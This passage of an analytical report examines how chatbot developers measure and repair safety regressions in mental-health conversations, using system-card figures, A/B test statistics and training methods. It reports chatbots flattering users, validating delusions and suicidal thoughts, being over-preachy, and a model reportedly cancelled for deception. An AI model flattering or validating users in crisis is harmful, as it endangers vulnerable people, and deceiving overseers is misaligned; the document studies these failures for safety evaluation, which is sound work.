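| Messages per version | Bad answers expected, old and new | Chance of detecting the 20% rise | Smallest rise detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
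| 5 million | 25 and 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 20 million | 100 and 120 | 27% | 44% |
| 86 million | 430 and 516 | 80% | 20% |

With five million messages per version, the company would miss the rise nine times out of ten, and about a quarter of the time the worse version would look better. The same number of messages would usually be enough to confirm a 65 percent fall from the same starting point, so a test large enough to show a big improvement can still miss a moderate worsening.

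Real tests need more messages than the formula suggests. If the grader marks another 50 good answers per million as bad, the company has to distinguish a rate of 55 per million from 56, which takes about 870 million messages per version. The company also needs about ten times as many messages if bad answers come in runs of ten within one conversation, because each run amounts to a single event.

ChatGPT has enough users for tests of this kind. If users send 20 messages a week on average, 86 million messages are one week's traffic from 4.3 million people, less than half a percent of its users. A chatbot with a million users, half of them on each version, would need almost nine weeks to collect that many messages per version. But a larger test means more people use the worse version before anyone knows it is worse.

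Messages accumulate much faster after launch, but if everyone has the new version, the company has no group on the old one to compare it with. A rise in bad answers could then be due to a frightening week in the news rather than the new version. To keep a comparison, a company could leave a small group of users on the old version for a few weeks.

### GPT-5.1: more conversational

OpenAI reports its offline results in system cards. The table below converts its not_unsafe scores into failure rates by subtracting them from 1, which makes changes easier to see. For example, a fall in the score from 0.97 to 0.90 means the failure rate more than tripled, from 3% to 10%. In the dynamic tests, the rates are percentages of messages, not conversations. OpenAI changes its tests and graders from card to card, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

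| New version and the one before it | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, after GPT-5 Instant (October) | Mental health, static | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| | Emotional reliance, static | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| | Suicidal or self-harm intent, static | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, after GPT-5.2 Instant | Self-harm, static | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| | Self-harm, dynamic | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| | Mental health, dynamic | 0.0% | 1.5% |
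| | Emotional reliance, dynamic | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | Self-harm, dynamic | 3.3% | 9.9% |
| | Mental health, dynamic | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| | Emotional reliance, dynamic | 1.1% | 3.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model. Its score fell from 0.944 to 0.883 on the mental-health test and from 0.986 to 0.945 on the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI called these regressions slight, but the failure rate doubled on the first test and nearly quadrupled on the second. Both rates stayed well below those of the August 2025 version, which failed 74.9 percent of the mental-health test and 31.2 percent of the emotional-reliance test.

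OpenAI also published its A/B test results for each area, but cautioned that they had "wide error bars" because undesired answers are rare and A/B tests are small. For GPT-5.1 Instant, the results suggested a slight improvement on mental health, no change on self-harm and a decline on emotional reliance, all with low statistical confidence. Both kinds of test therefore suggested a decline on emotional reliance, the area that a more conversational manner seems most likely to affect. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating further.

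For the slower GPT-5.1 Thinking, however, the failure rate on the offline test of emotional reliance rose from 18.8 to 21.5 percent, while live measurements showed an improvement with high confidence. This suggests that live and offline results can disagree for reasons other than chance, which matters for the later releases. OpenAI explains that its offline test conversations are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models. A new model could be worse at recovering from such conversations but get into fewer of them, as seems to have happened with sycophancy in Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

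Another developer, xAI, released Grok 4.1 the same month, tuned for style and personality. In the model card, xAI reported a higher rate of sycophancy than for Grok 4. This rate measures how often the model gives way to users' mistaken views. It doesn't cover how the model treats someone in crisis, so the increase is a warning sign more than a finding about mental health.

### GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3: too cautious, then less so

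Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier models on its tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. Figures in the GPT-5.3 Instant card support this for the Instant models. On the dynamic mental-health test, GPT-5.1 Instant failed in 16.8 percent of messages and GPT-5.2 Instant in none. On self-harm, the failure rate fell from 15.5 to 8.0 percent.

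GPT-5.2 Instant had a not_unsafe score of 1.000 on mental health, but users still complained that GPT-5.2 was preachy. Needless warnings don't lower this score, so it could reflect either excellent judgment or over-intervention.

OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 Instant to have fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". Its self-harm score fell from 0.923 to 0.895 in the static test, which means about a third more failures, and from 0.920 to 0.911 in the dynamic test, which means about a ninth more. It still scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant on both tests. Failures on emotional reliance, however, fell to a sixth of their previous level.

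A model that has learned to leave out caveats may also leave out the question that would have revealed a crisis. This could explain GPT-5.3 Instant's regression on self-harm. The model's lower HealthBench score for seeking context before a referral is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. OpenAI acknowledged the regression and said it had seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during "online experimentation".

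### GPT-5.6: a significant regression

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions that entered ChatGPT in August, shows a larger fall. On the dynamic self-harm test, which is designed to provoke violations, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. That is about one violation in every ten messages, up from about one in thirty. OpenAI described the fall as statistically significant.

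Whether GPT-5.6 Sol looks like an improvement depends on the baseline. OpenAI's June update had reduced self-harm failures from 14.8 to 3.3 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost much of that gain. It was still better than GPT-5.5 Instant as launched in May, which failed 16.1 percent of the time. Comparing only May with August would show progress but miss that many users had been talking to a safer model in July.

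GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.911 on the same test, also well below the June version, but OpenAI names only Sol when it discusses the regression. The three models scored about the same on the static self-harm test, between 0.932 and 0.937, so OpenAI would have missed the problem without the test that let conversations develop.

On emotional reliance, Sol's failure rate was about three and a half times that of the June version, but OpenAI called the two "largely comparable" because the difference was not statistically significant. The fall on self-harm was significant, and together the two results allow a rough estimate of the size of the tests. If both used the usual 5 percent threshold and had the same number of independent observations, that number was between about 110 and 240 per model. With fewer, the fall on self-harm would not have been significant, and with more, the difference on emotional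 reliance would have been. The tests may contain many more messages, but messages from one conversation are not independent. The increase in emotional reliance failures could therefore be chance, or it could be real and the test too small to confirm it.

### Users under 18

OpenAI began publishing separate results for users under 18 with GPT-5.6. Its rules for these users are stricter on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Sol's failure rate on eating disorders was 19.2 percent, down from 36.5 percent for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The failure rate also fell on self-harm, from 2.3 to 1.3 percent, but rose on emotional reliance, from 6.3 to 7.9 percent.

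OpenAI wrote that no differences from the GPT-5.5 versions were statistically significant. That is surprising for eating disorders, where the score rose by 17 points. By the usual significance test, a gap of that size becomes significant with about 50 independent conversations per model. Either the evaluation used very few conversations or OpenAI did not mean the statement to cover every category. An evaluation that small could easily miss a decline as well.

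GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI reports the largest gains on the tests for eating disorders and for age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. It had built the protections for teenagers into Astra's post-training and ran the tests with them switched on.

### GPT-6 and GPT-6.2

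OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats, which users had complained about in GPT-5.2. But on self-harm, Sol scored 0.901, while its predecessor, the June version, scored 0.967, so a model could beat Sol and still do worse than the June version. To show that the new model does as well as the June version on self-harm, OpenAI would have to run both on the same test.

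For the October versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI kept separate results for users under 18 alongside the mental-health tests, and reported on cases that users had flagged. The October addendum on GPT-6.1 Terra has the same sections, so separate under-18 results seem to have become routine.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November and covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Six days later, OpenAI began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for chat on paid plans. This version needs its own mental-health results because models with the same name can behave differently. In August, OpenAI had to distinguish the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT from the July version of the same name, which stayed in its coding and work products, and it tested the ChatGPT version separately.

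### Were the online tests large enough?

OpenAI released both GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.6 despite their worse self-harm scores because, it said, it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in live use. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the tests, but neither card gives that size, a rate of bad answers or a margin of error. In November 2025, OpenAI had at least reported a direction and a level of confidence for each area.

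Detecting a rise in live failures like GPT-5.6's would take far fewer messages than detecting one like GPT-5.3's. Suppose that live failures start at five per million messages and rise in the same proportion as on the offline tests. Detecting a tripling, like GPT-5.6 Sol's on the dynamic test, would take only about 1.6 million messages per version. Detecting a rise like GPT-5.3 Instant's would take about 28 million if it matched the static test, and about 260 million if it matched the smaller rise on the dynamic test. A modest A/B test might therefore have been able to rule out a tripling for GPT-5.6, but it could have provided very little evidence about GPT-5.3. Live rates may not follow the offline ones, and false alarms and clustering would increase all three numbers.

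A regression could also be real but not appear in live use. The simulated users push the model towards failure, which few real users do. OpenAI runs its offline tests without the product's extra safeguards, which may catch some of the bad answers. If so, ordinary users may have been no worse off. But an A/B test may be too short to capture harm that develops over weeks, and its detector may miss people who only hint at their plans.

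OpenAI promised in March to keep monitoring GPT-5.3 Instant and to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". In August, it repeated the promise in nearly the same words for GPT-5.6, without reporting what the earlier investigation had found. Those findings would have been useful because OpenAI could correct the offline tests if they exaggerate the danger, and should stop relying on the online tests to justify a release if they are too weak.

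Under a stricter rule, the company would decide beforehand how large an increase in bad answers it could tolerate, say 20 percent, and release the model only if the data ruled out a larger one. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. A small test that merely failed to detect an increase would no longer be enough to justify release. At five bad answers per million messages, the company would need about 79 million messages per version, even if the two versions were equally safe.

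Williams and colleagues' method of replaying old conversations with the new model could also make the comparison more precise. OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 includes a section on using this method to forecast changes in disallowed content.

### The promise to block launches

In 2025, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavior problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5.6 seems close to that situation. A proxy measurement showed a significant regression on self-harm, but live tests looked fine and OpenAI released the model.

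That does not quite break a promise, because OpenAI never said that every regression would stop a launch and has not published a threshold for stopping one. It also handled these releases better than the one in April 2025, because it measured the right behavior, noticed the decline and told the public. It also used live tests to check for undesirable answers, not only to find out which version people liked.

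OpenAI could also have argued that the new model would do more good than harm. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts and gave better answers on general health. Many people would benefit from that, including some who are unwell. But this argument is different from the claim that self-harm answers had not become worse in practice. To make it, OpenAI would have to say how much worse those answers could get before the benefits no longer justified a release.

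OpenAI appears to block some launches. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the company scrapped the model because it did not meet safety standards. The reported fault was deception, so the case does not show what OpenAI would do about a decline in mental-health safety. If OpenAI rejects a candidate model for its answers to suicidal users, it may never publish a system card for that model, so outsiders mainly see the regressions that the company decided to accept.

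### Was the new tone responsible?

GPT-5.1 Instant became more conversational and did worse on emotional reliance, and GPT-5.3 Instant dropped its caveats and did worse on self-harm. The results from Ibrahim and colleagues make it plausible that the personality changes damaged safety, but the system cards can't establish this because each update changed several things at once.

GPT-5.1 Instant also followed instructions better and could decide when to reason before answering. Either change might affect a mental-health score. For example, a model that follows instructions more closely may be more likely to comply when a user asks it to stop suggesting a therapist. GPT-5.3 Instant used web search results differently, and GPT-5.6 replaced one model with two others of different sizes. The training data may also have changed in each case.

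The scores do not follow tone closely either. GPT-5.3 Instant became less cautious in tone but improved on emotional reliance. In the August card, the June update to GPT-5.5 Instant changed the emotional-reliance score by only 0.001, while the self-harm score rose by 0.115. If a single personality trait governed all three risks, the scores would probably move together more often.

To isolate the effect of tone, a company would train two models that differ only in the examples that teach tone, then run the same tests on both. Checking every combination of three changes would take eight models, which is expensive but feasible if the company starts with smaller models. A change made only through the system prompt is much easier to study. When OpenAI used a new prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January 2026, it could have run the dynamic tests on the same model with the old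 prompt and then with the new one. Any difference beyond chance would then have come from the prompt.

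## Changing the model and the product

If a chatbot's new version responds badly to people in distress, the company can repair the model or add protections around it. The quickest repair is to give the model new instructions, while further training takes longer. Protections such as crisis banners and alerts to relatives don't change the model's answers. A change of personality therefore affects them less, but they can also fix fewer problems.

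### Editing the system prompt

Editing the system prompt is the natural emergency measure because the change takes effect immediately and the company can undo it just as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt before it had finished rolling back the model. Prompt edits suit faults that a sentence or two can describe, such as gushing praise at the start of every answer.

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact on model outputs" than post-training. It gave no figures. Simulations by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a direct rule can have a large effect, though their accuracy prompt also made the models colder. A change meant to reduce flattery also affects replies to users who have just disclosed something painful.

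A prompt also can't supply judgment that the model lacks. An instruction not to encourage delusions helps only if the model recognizes one, and the woman with the number plates will not call her belief a delusion. One alternative is to have the model assess, before each reply, whether the user holds delusional beliefs. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares this method with a fixed safety prompt, which adds no work per message. Its 30 simulated people each express the same distress with and without a delusion. A company could copy that design to find out whether a patch addresses the delusion or only the distress.

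### Training against sycophancy

For GPT-5, OpenAI moved the correction for sycophancy into post-training. It scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and used the scores as a reward signal. This training makes sycophancy less likely in general, including kinds that nobody thought to forbid in a prompt.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
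|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, quick model | 0.052 | 69% lower (free users), 75% lower (paid users) |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | – |

The quick model's offline score fell by 64 percent, close to the drop in live use. The live figures were preliminary and came from a random sample of answers in early A/B tests. A random sample is enough here because sycophancy, unlike talk of suicide, is common. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward signal may not account for the whole drop.

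The repair did much less for people in crisis. OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" answers in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, but that version later scored only 0.273 on the static mental-health test. Some dangerous answers contain no flattery. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. A chatbot that merely asks curious questions could reinforce the idea.

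A penalty for sycophancy can also be too strong. In the earlier example of the user who had stopped taking medication, the flattering answer scored higher than the careful one, 0.736 to 0.728, once user approval made up 18 percent of the weight. Suppose the company subtracts k × S from each reward, where S is a sycophancy score of 0.7 for the flattering answer and 0.1 for the careful one. The careful answer then scores higher if k is above about 0.013.

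A third possible answer says only "Call your prescriber." It is correct but cold, with P = 0.78, U = 0.30 and S = 0, so its reward is 0.694 whatever the penalty. It scores higher than the careful answer once k exceeds 0.34. If the grader mistakes sympathy for flattery and gives the careful answer an S of 0.3, that threshold falls to about 0.11, so a small grading error removes most of the range of good settings for k. Anthropic seems to have had this problem with Haiku 4.5, whose pushback users sometimes found excessive.

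### Training on clinicians' answers

OpenAI had clinicians write ideal replies to mental-health prompts, because lowering the reward for bad answers doesn't show a model what a good answer looks like. In this kind of training, the company shows the model a prompt with the desired reply and adjusts the model to make similar replies more likely. This method suits situations that the model misreads, such as a delusion stated calmly or a hint at suicide.

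To check the October 2025 update, OpenAI had clinicians compare more than 1,800 answers from the new model and older ones, and used automated graders to score the new model on over 1,000 difficult conversations for each risk. The last column of the table below shows how much the failure rate fell, calculated from OpenAI's compliance scores.

| Risk | Clinicians: fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Automated tests: fewer failures than the August GPT-5 |
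|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 94% |

OpenAI said the August model was already better than GPT-4o, so the new model's gain over GPT-4o should be larger than its gain over the August model. But clinicians, who compared it with GPT-4o, found a smaller gain in all three areas than the automated tests, which compared it with the August model. One likely reason is that the automated graders applied the same taxonomies OpenAI had used in training, while clinicians applied their own standards. Clinicians also disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time, which tends to make a real difference look smaller. The automated tests may also have contained many of the August model's own failures, which would make the gain over that model look larger. The clinicians' figures, which still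 show a substantial improvement, are probably the better guide to how much the answers improved.

The update combined several kinds of training, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the written answers contributed. Training on these answers may also lead the model to use their style where it is inappropriate. OpenAI's sample reply to a man who believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts includes a five-step grounding exercise, a list of people to talk to and a crisis number, none of which would suit someone nervous about a deadline. A training set therefore also needs conversations about everyday stress, with short ideal answers that do not refer the user to anyone.

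### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced this in GPT-5, which judges the answer instead of the request. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the next stage of training, each answer earns

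r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness can be indirect, so an answer that withholds what the user asked for but serves the user's wellbeing may still score well.

Suppose the user who has lost a job asks where to buy an object that could be used for self-harm. A reply that names a shop might have h = 0.9 but s = 0, so it scores 0. A reply that gives only a helpline number, with h = 0.2 and s = 1, scores 0.2. A third reply, which leaves out the shop, asks about suicidal thoughts and offers help with the rent, might score 0.7. The old method gave a model much less incentive to produce the third reply instead of the second.

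Multiplying the scores works less well when a violation is mild. For example, a reply that half agrees with a delusion might get h = 0.9 and s = 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. A reply that gently questions the belief, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, would get 0.60. Training would favor the half-agreement unless the helpfulness grader gave it a lower h because agreement does not help this user.

Safe-completion training did better than refusal training in a controlled experiment on two models that were otherwise the same. Human reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30 percent. The safe-completion model's mistakes were also milder,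 and it gave a third fewer answers that reviewers called clearly unsafe.

However, the prompts dealt with crime, erotic content, hate and private information, not self-harm or delusion, so the evidence for mental health is indirect. The danger in answering a question about explosives is in the details, which a model can leave out, whereas even a single sympathetic "yes" may be dangerous for a delusional user.

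### One full cycle at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) traces sycophancy from live conversations to a retrained model. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from separate users. An automated classifier picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged these for sycophancy, checking, for example, whether Claude held its position when challenged and kept its praise in proportion.

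Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these guidance conversations, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Anthropic chose to work on relationships because that topic produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations. It made up 12 percent of all the guidance conversations, and therefore about a third of the sycophantic ones. In those, Claude typically agreed that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted it to.

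Looking for causes, Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. At these rates, six extra points of pushback would raise sycophancy by only about half a point, but sycophancy in relationship conversations was 16 points above the average. Users' one-sided stories probably matter more than pushback, or else Claude yields more easily when the argument is about someone who isn't there.

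The company used the patterns to write synthetic training scenarios in which users criticize Claude's first assessment or supply a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the constitution.

Anthropic tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier ones had been sycophantic. It had also used this technique, called prefilling, in 2025. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and improved in other subjects too. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 said the texts were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout.

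Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the two models. Claude models did the grading at every stage, and people checked only a small subset, although Anthropic advises grant applicants against using a model to grade others in the same family. If Opus 4.6 supplied some of the failures in the test, the comparison was also biased against that model. The rate halved in a stress test, but the 25 percent rate in live use may not have. Repeating the March and April sample with Opus 4.7 users would show whether it did.

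Still, the cycle includes most of the steps needed for a repair, and a company could apply it to emotional reliance with little change. It would work less well for psychosis, because a random sample of a million conversations contains few cases to learn the patterns from.

### Routing sensitive messages to another model

Retraining helps only the people who use the new model. In September 2025, many ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o, and OpenAI wanted to protect them too. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. It argued that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

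Tests of the system began that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switches models only temporarily and for single messages, and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. Many paying users were furious. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the system off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch had happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers".

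The complaint about secrecy seems justified, since users have to suspect a switch before they can ask about it. An opt-out is harder to defend, because the people most attached to an agreeable model would be among the first to use it. But when these users confide in a familiar model and routing gives the next reply to a different one, the switch may feel like the rejection that critics of automatic referral describe.

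Many of those switches would be mistakes. In the earlier example, only 9 percent of the psychosis detector's flags were correct, so ten out of eleven switches would interrupt a user who showed no signs of psychosis. A company can require stronger signs before switching, but it will then miss more people who only hint at a problem.

The second model also has to handle the problem better than the first. On OpenAI's offline test of emotional reliance in November 2025, GPT-5 Thinking failed 18.8 percent of the time and the October version of GPT-5 Instant failed 1.4 percent. Sending an over-attached user to the reasoning model might have made the answers worse. OpenAI's general case for reasoning models doesn't show that they handle every risk better, so a company should test the second model on each risk before sending users to it.

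### Classifiers and crisis banners

Anthropic uses a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai, to trigger crisis banners, which draw on a network of services in more than 170 countries. The banners are well suited to cases where Claude fails to refer a user to help. Because they don't depend on what Claude writes, they should appear whether Claude is warm or blunt. A personality change could still affect them indirectly if users start to express themselves differently.

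OpenAI also uses classifiers to block answers that go against its models' safety training, with stricter protection for minors and people who are not logged in. It admitted in August 2025 that some harmful content had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more harmful content but also blocks more answers unnecessarily. A company can set a much lower threshold for showing banners, because an unnecessary banner only takes up some space on the screen.

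A banner with a crisis number does not change the chatbot's reply. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), simulated users in crisis talked to publicly available chatbots. Grok gave crisis lines in a reply that also validated the user's suicidal thoughts. Gemini described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, with no referral. Grok's reply would pass a test that only checked for a crisis number. A banner would have supplied the crisis number that Gemini left out, but the harmful description would have remained.

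### Safety summaries

Classifiers and routers that look at one message at a time can miss a risk that builds up over several. For example, a man might write on Monday that he won't be around by summer, then open a new chat on Thursday to ask how to transfer ownership of his dog, which seems harmless without Monday's message.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two fixes for this. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation. It also introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when a serious safety concern arises. OpenAI says they are not general memory. Keeping the two separate makes sense because OpenAI had found that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy.

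| Difficult test cases | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | Safe responses up 50% | Up 16% |
| Risk emerges across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Up 39% | Up 52% |

These are large gains, but OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A rate that rises by 50 percent must have started at two thirds or lower, because it cannot end above 100 percent. Before the update, ChatGPT must therefore have failed to give the intended response in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If OpenAI meant percentage points, ChatGPT failed in at least half. The test cases were deliberately hard, so failure rates in ordinary conversations would be lower.

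The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score matters more because a false note that someone is suicidal could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously in unrelated conversations, and the user may not know why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. That is reassuring about most users, but it doesn't show how a mistaken note affects the few who have one.

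The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not yet delusions or emotional reliance, which also tend to develop over many conversations.

### Break reminders and alerts

Since August 2025, OpenAI has shown a pop-up during long sessions that asks whether this is a good time for a break. The user can click "Keep chatting" to continue. OpenAI published no results when it announced the feature. The pop-up fits the company's statements that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but a break does not repair a conversation that has gone wrong, because someone who returns to the same chat an hour later gets a reply based on the same earlier messages. Opening a new chat would do more to interrupt a drift.

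A chatbot product can alert someone outside the conversation when a user may be at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes such alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. If software detects possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case and contacts the parents if it sees signs of acute distress, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI accepted that this would cause some false alarms because it thought staying silent would be worse.

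OpenAI introduced a voluntary version for adults in May 2026. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). If the software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers decide whether to send the notification, and OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour. The notification gives the general reason but does not include any of the chat.

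Alerts suit acute danger, when a call from a relative may help more than any chatbot reply. They do little for people who have withdrawn from everyone and may have nobody to name as a contact. Some users may also avoid the subject if they know someone could be alerted. Reviewing cases also requires staff. If one in a hundred of the 1.5 million weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had a contact, the team would have to review about 15,000 cases a week, or 90 an hour, before counting false alarms.

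### The teen version

OpenAI's protections for teenagers cover the chatbot's manner, which most protections leave alone. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version launched on 18 August that should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it is conscious or has feelings. Users can change its colors and voice, and the app regularly reminds them that they are talking to an AI and suggests breaks. Parents with linked accounts can now also receive alerts about eating disorders.

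This directly addresses emotional reliance. If a 15-year-old asks "Do you miss me when I'm gone?", the chatbot should answer kindly without pretending to be a friend.

OpenAI places users in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its automated systems can make mistakes. An adult wrongly placed in the teen version loses some freedom and will probably complain, but a teenager mistaken for an adult gets the ordinary personality and has no reason to report the error. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would apply teen settings when it was unsure of someone's age, which is the right default.

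### Does safety hold across the presets?

Adults can choose from seven styles in ChatGPT: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. A new choice applies to every chat, including existing ones. OpenAI tells users that the choice does not change the chatbot's safety rules, but its help page includes no test results to support this.

The page does show how much the replies to a worried person differ between styles. When a user asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly reply is "Probably. But that’s not a moral failing", and the Efficient reply is "You are assuming intent from silence." Neither is dangerous, but the same rules could lead to different outcomes in the two styles, because a user who was about to mention something worse might well go on after the first reply and stop after the second.

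Research on other personas has had mixed results. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two models through five tasks under seven persona conditions. Claude Sonnet was sycophantic about 15 percent of the time whatever the persona, while the rate for Nova Lite, which has weaker safety training, ranged from 5 to 50 percent. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025), making models less conscientious lowered their scores on truthfulness, ethics and sycophancy tests. Neither study tested ChatGPT's presets or users in crisis. The results suggest that OpenAI's assurance could well be true of a thoroughly trained model, but that it needs to be checked for each model, including the smaller ones that free users get.

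Presets also combine with memory and custom instructions. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models and found that personal information made them more emotionally aligned with the user. The effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing. A company can't test every combination, but it can test the seven presets with and without a typical chat history.

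Running the dynamic tests on all seven presets would cost the company little compared with training a model. But testing the other six against the default on three risks means 18 comparisons. At the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 60 percent if the comparisons are independent, so the company should repeat the test for any preset that looks worse before it changes anything.

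### Testing the model and testing the product

OpenAI's offline tests leave out the product's extra safeguards, whereas a person using ChatGPT gets the model together with a system prompt, a router, classifiers and perhaps a preset. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the developer interface and the ChatGPT website. A simulated user held 20-turn conversations with the models about conspiracies, delusions and grand theories. For the website tests, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

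GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as escalation or reinforcing delusions, through the developer interface as on the website. It referred users to help 40 times as often on the website as through the interface. GPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website. Tests through the developer interface would therefore have exaggerated the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. On the website, GPT-4o still showed three times as much harmful behavior as GPT-5. But GPT-5 averaged almost one instance of sycophancy per reply.

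The experiment was small, with 14 conversations per condition, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Transluce's much larger study found the consumer apps generally no safer than the developer versions, apart from the banners. Both results may be right, because they concern different models and periods. Companies therefore need to measure the gap between model and product each time, since they can't assume its size or even its direction.

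A model's behavior can also change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the developer interface in early October 2025 and compared the results with a test from mid-August. In August, harmful behaviors outnumbered good ones by about ten to one, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI released its improved GPT-5 Instant on 3 October, which may explain the change. If so, the results are some outside evidence that the update worked, but anyone still relying on the August test would have been describing a model that had been replaced.

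A good result for the whole product is weak evidence of how the model itself behaves. If a detector sends some dangerous messages to a second model that answers 2 percent of them badly, that figure doesn't show how the first model would have answered them.

| Situation | First model's failure rate | Share of dangerous messages detected | Product's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 80% | 3.6% |
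| The model gets worse | 20% | 80% | 5.6% |
| The detector gets worse | 10% | 40% | 6.8% |

In the second row, the model's failure rate doubles, but the product's rises by only about half. Businesses that build their own chatbots on the same model, without the router, would get the full increase. In the third row, a system card for the model would show no change, although users are worse off than in the second row. A warmer personality could cause this if it led people to hint at their plans in ways the detector had not learned to recognize.

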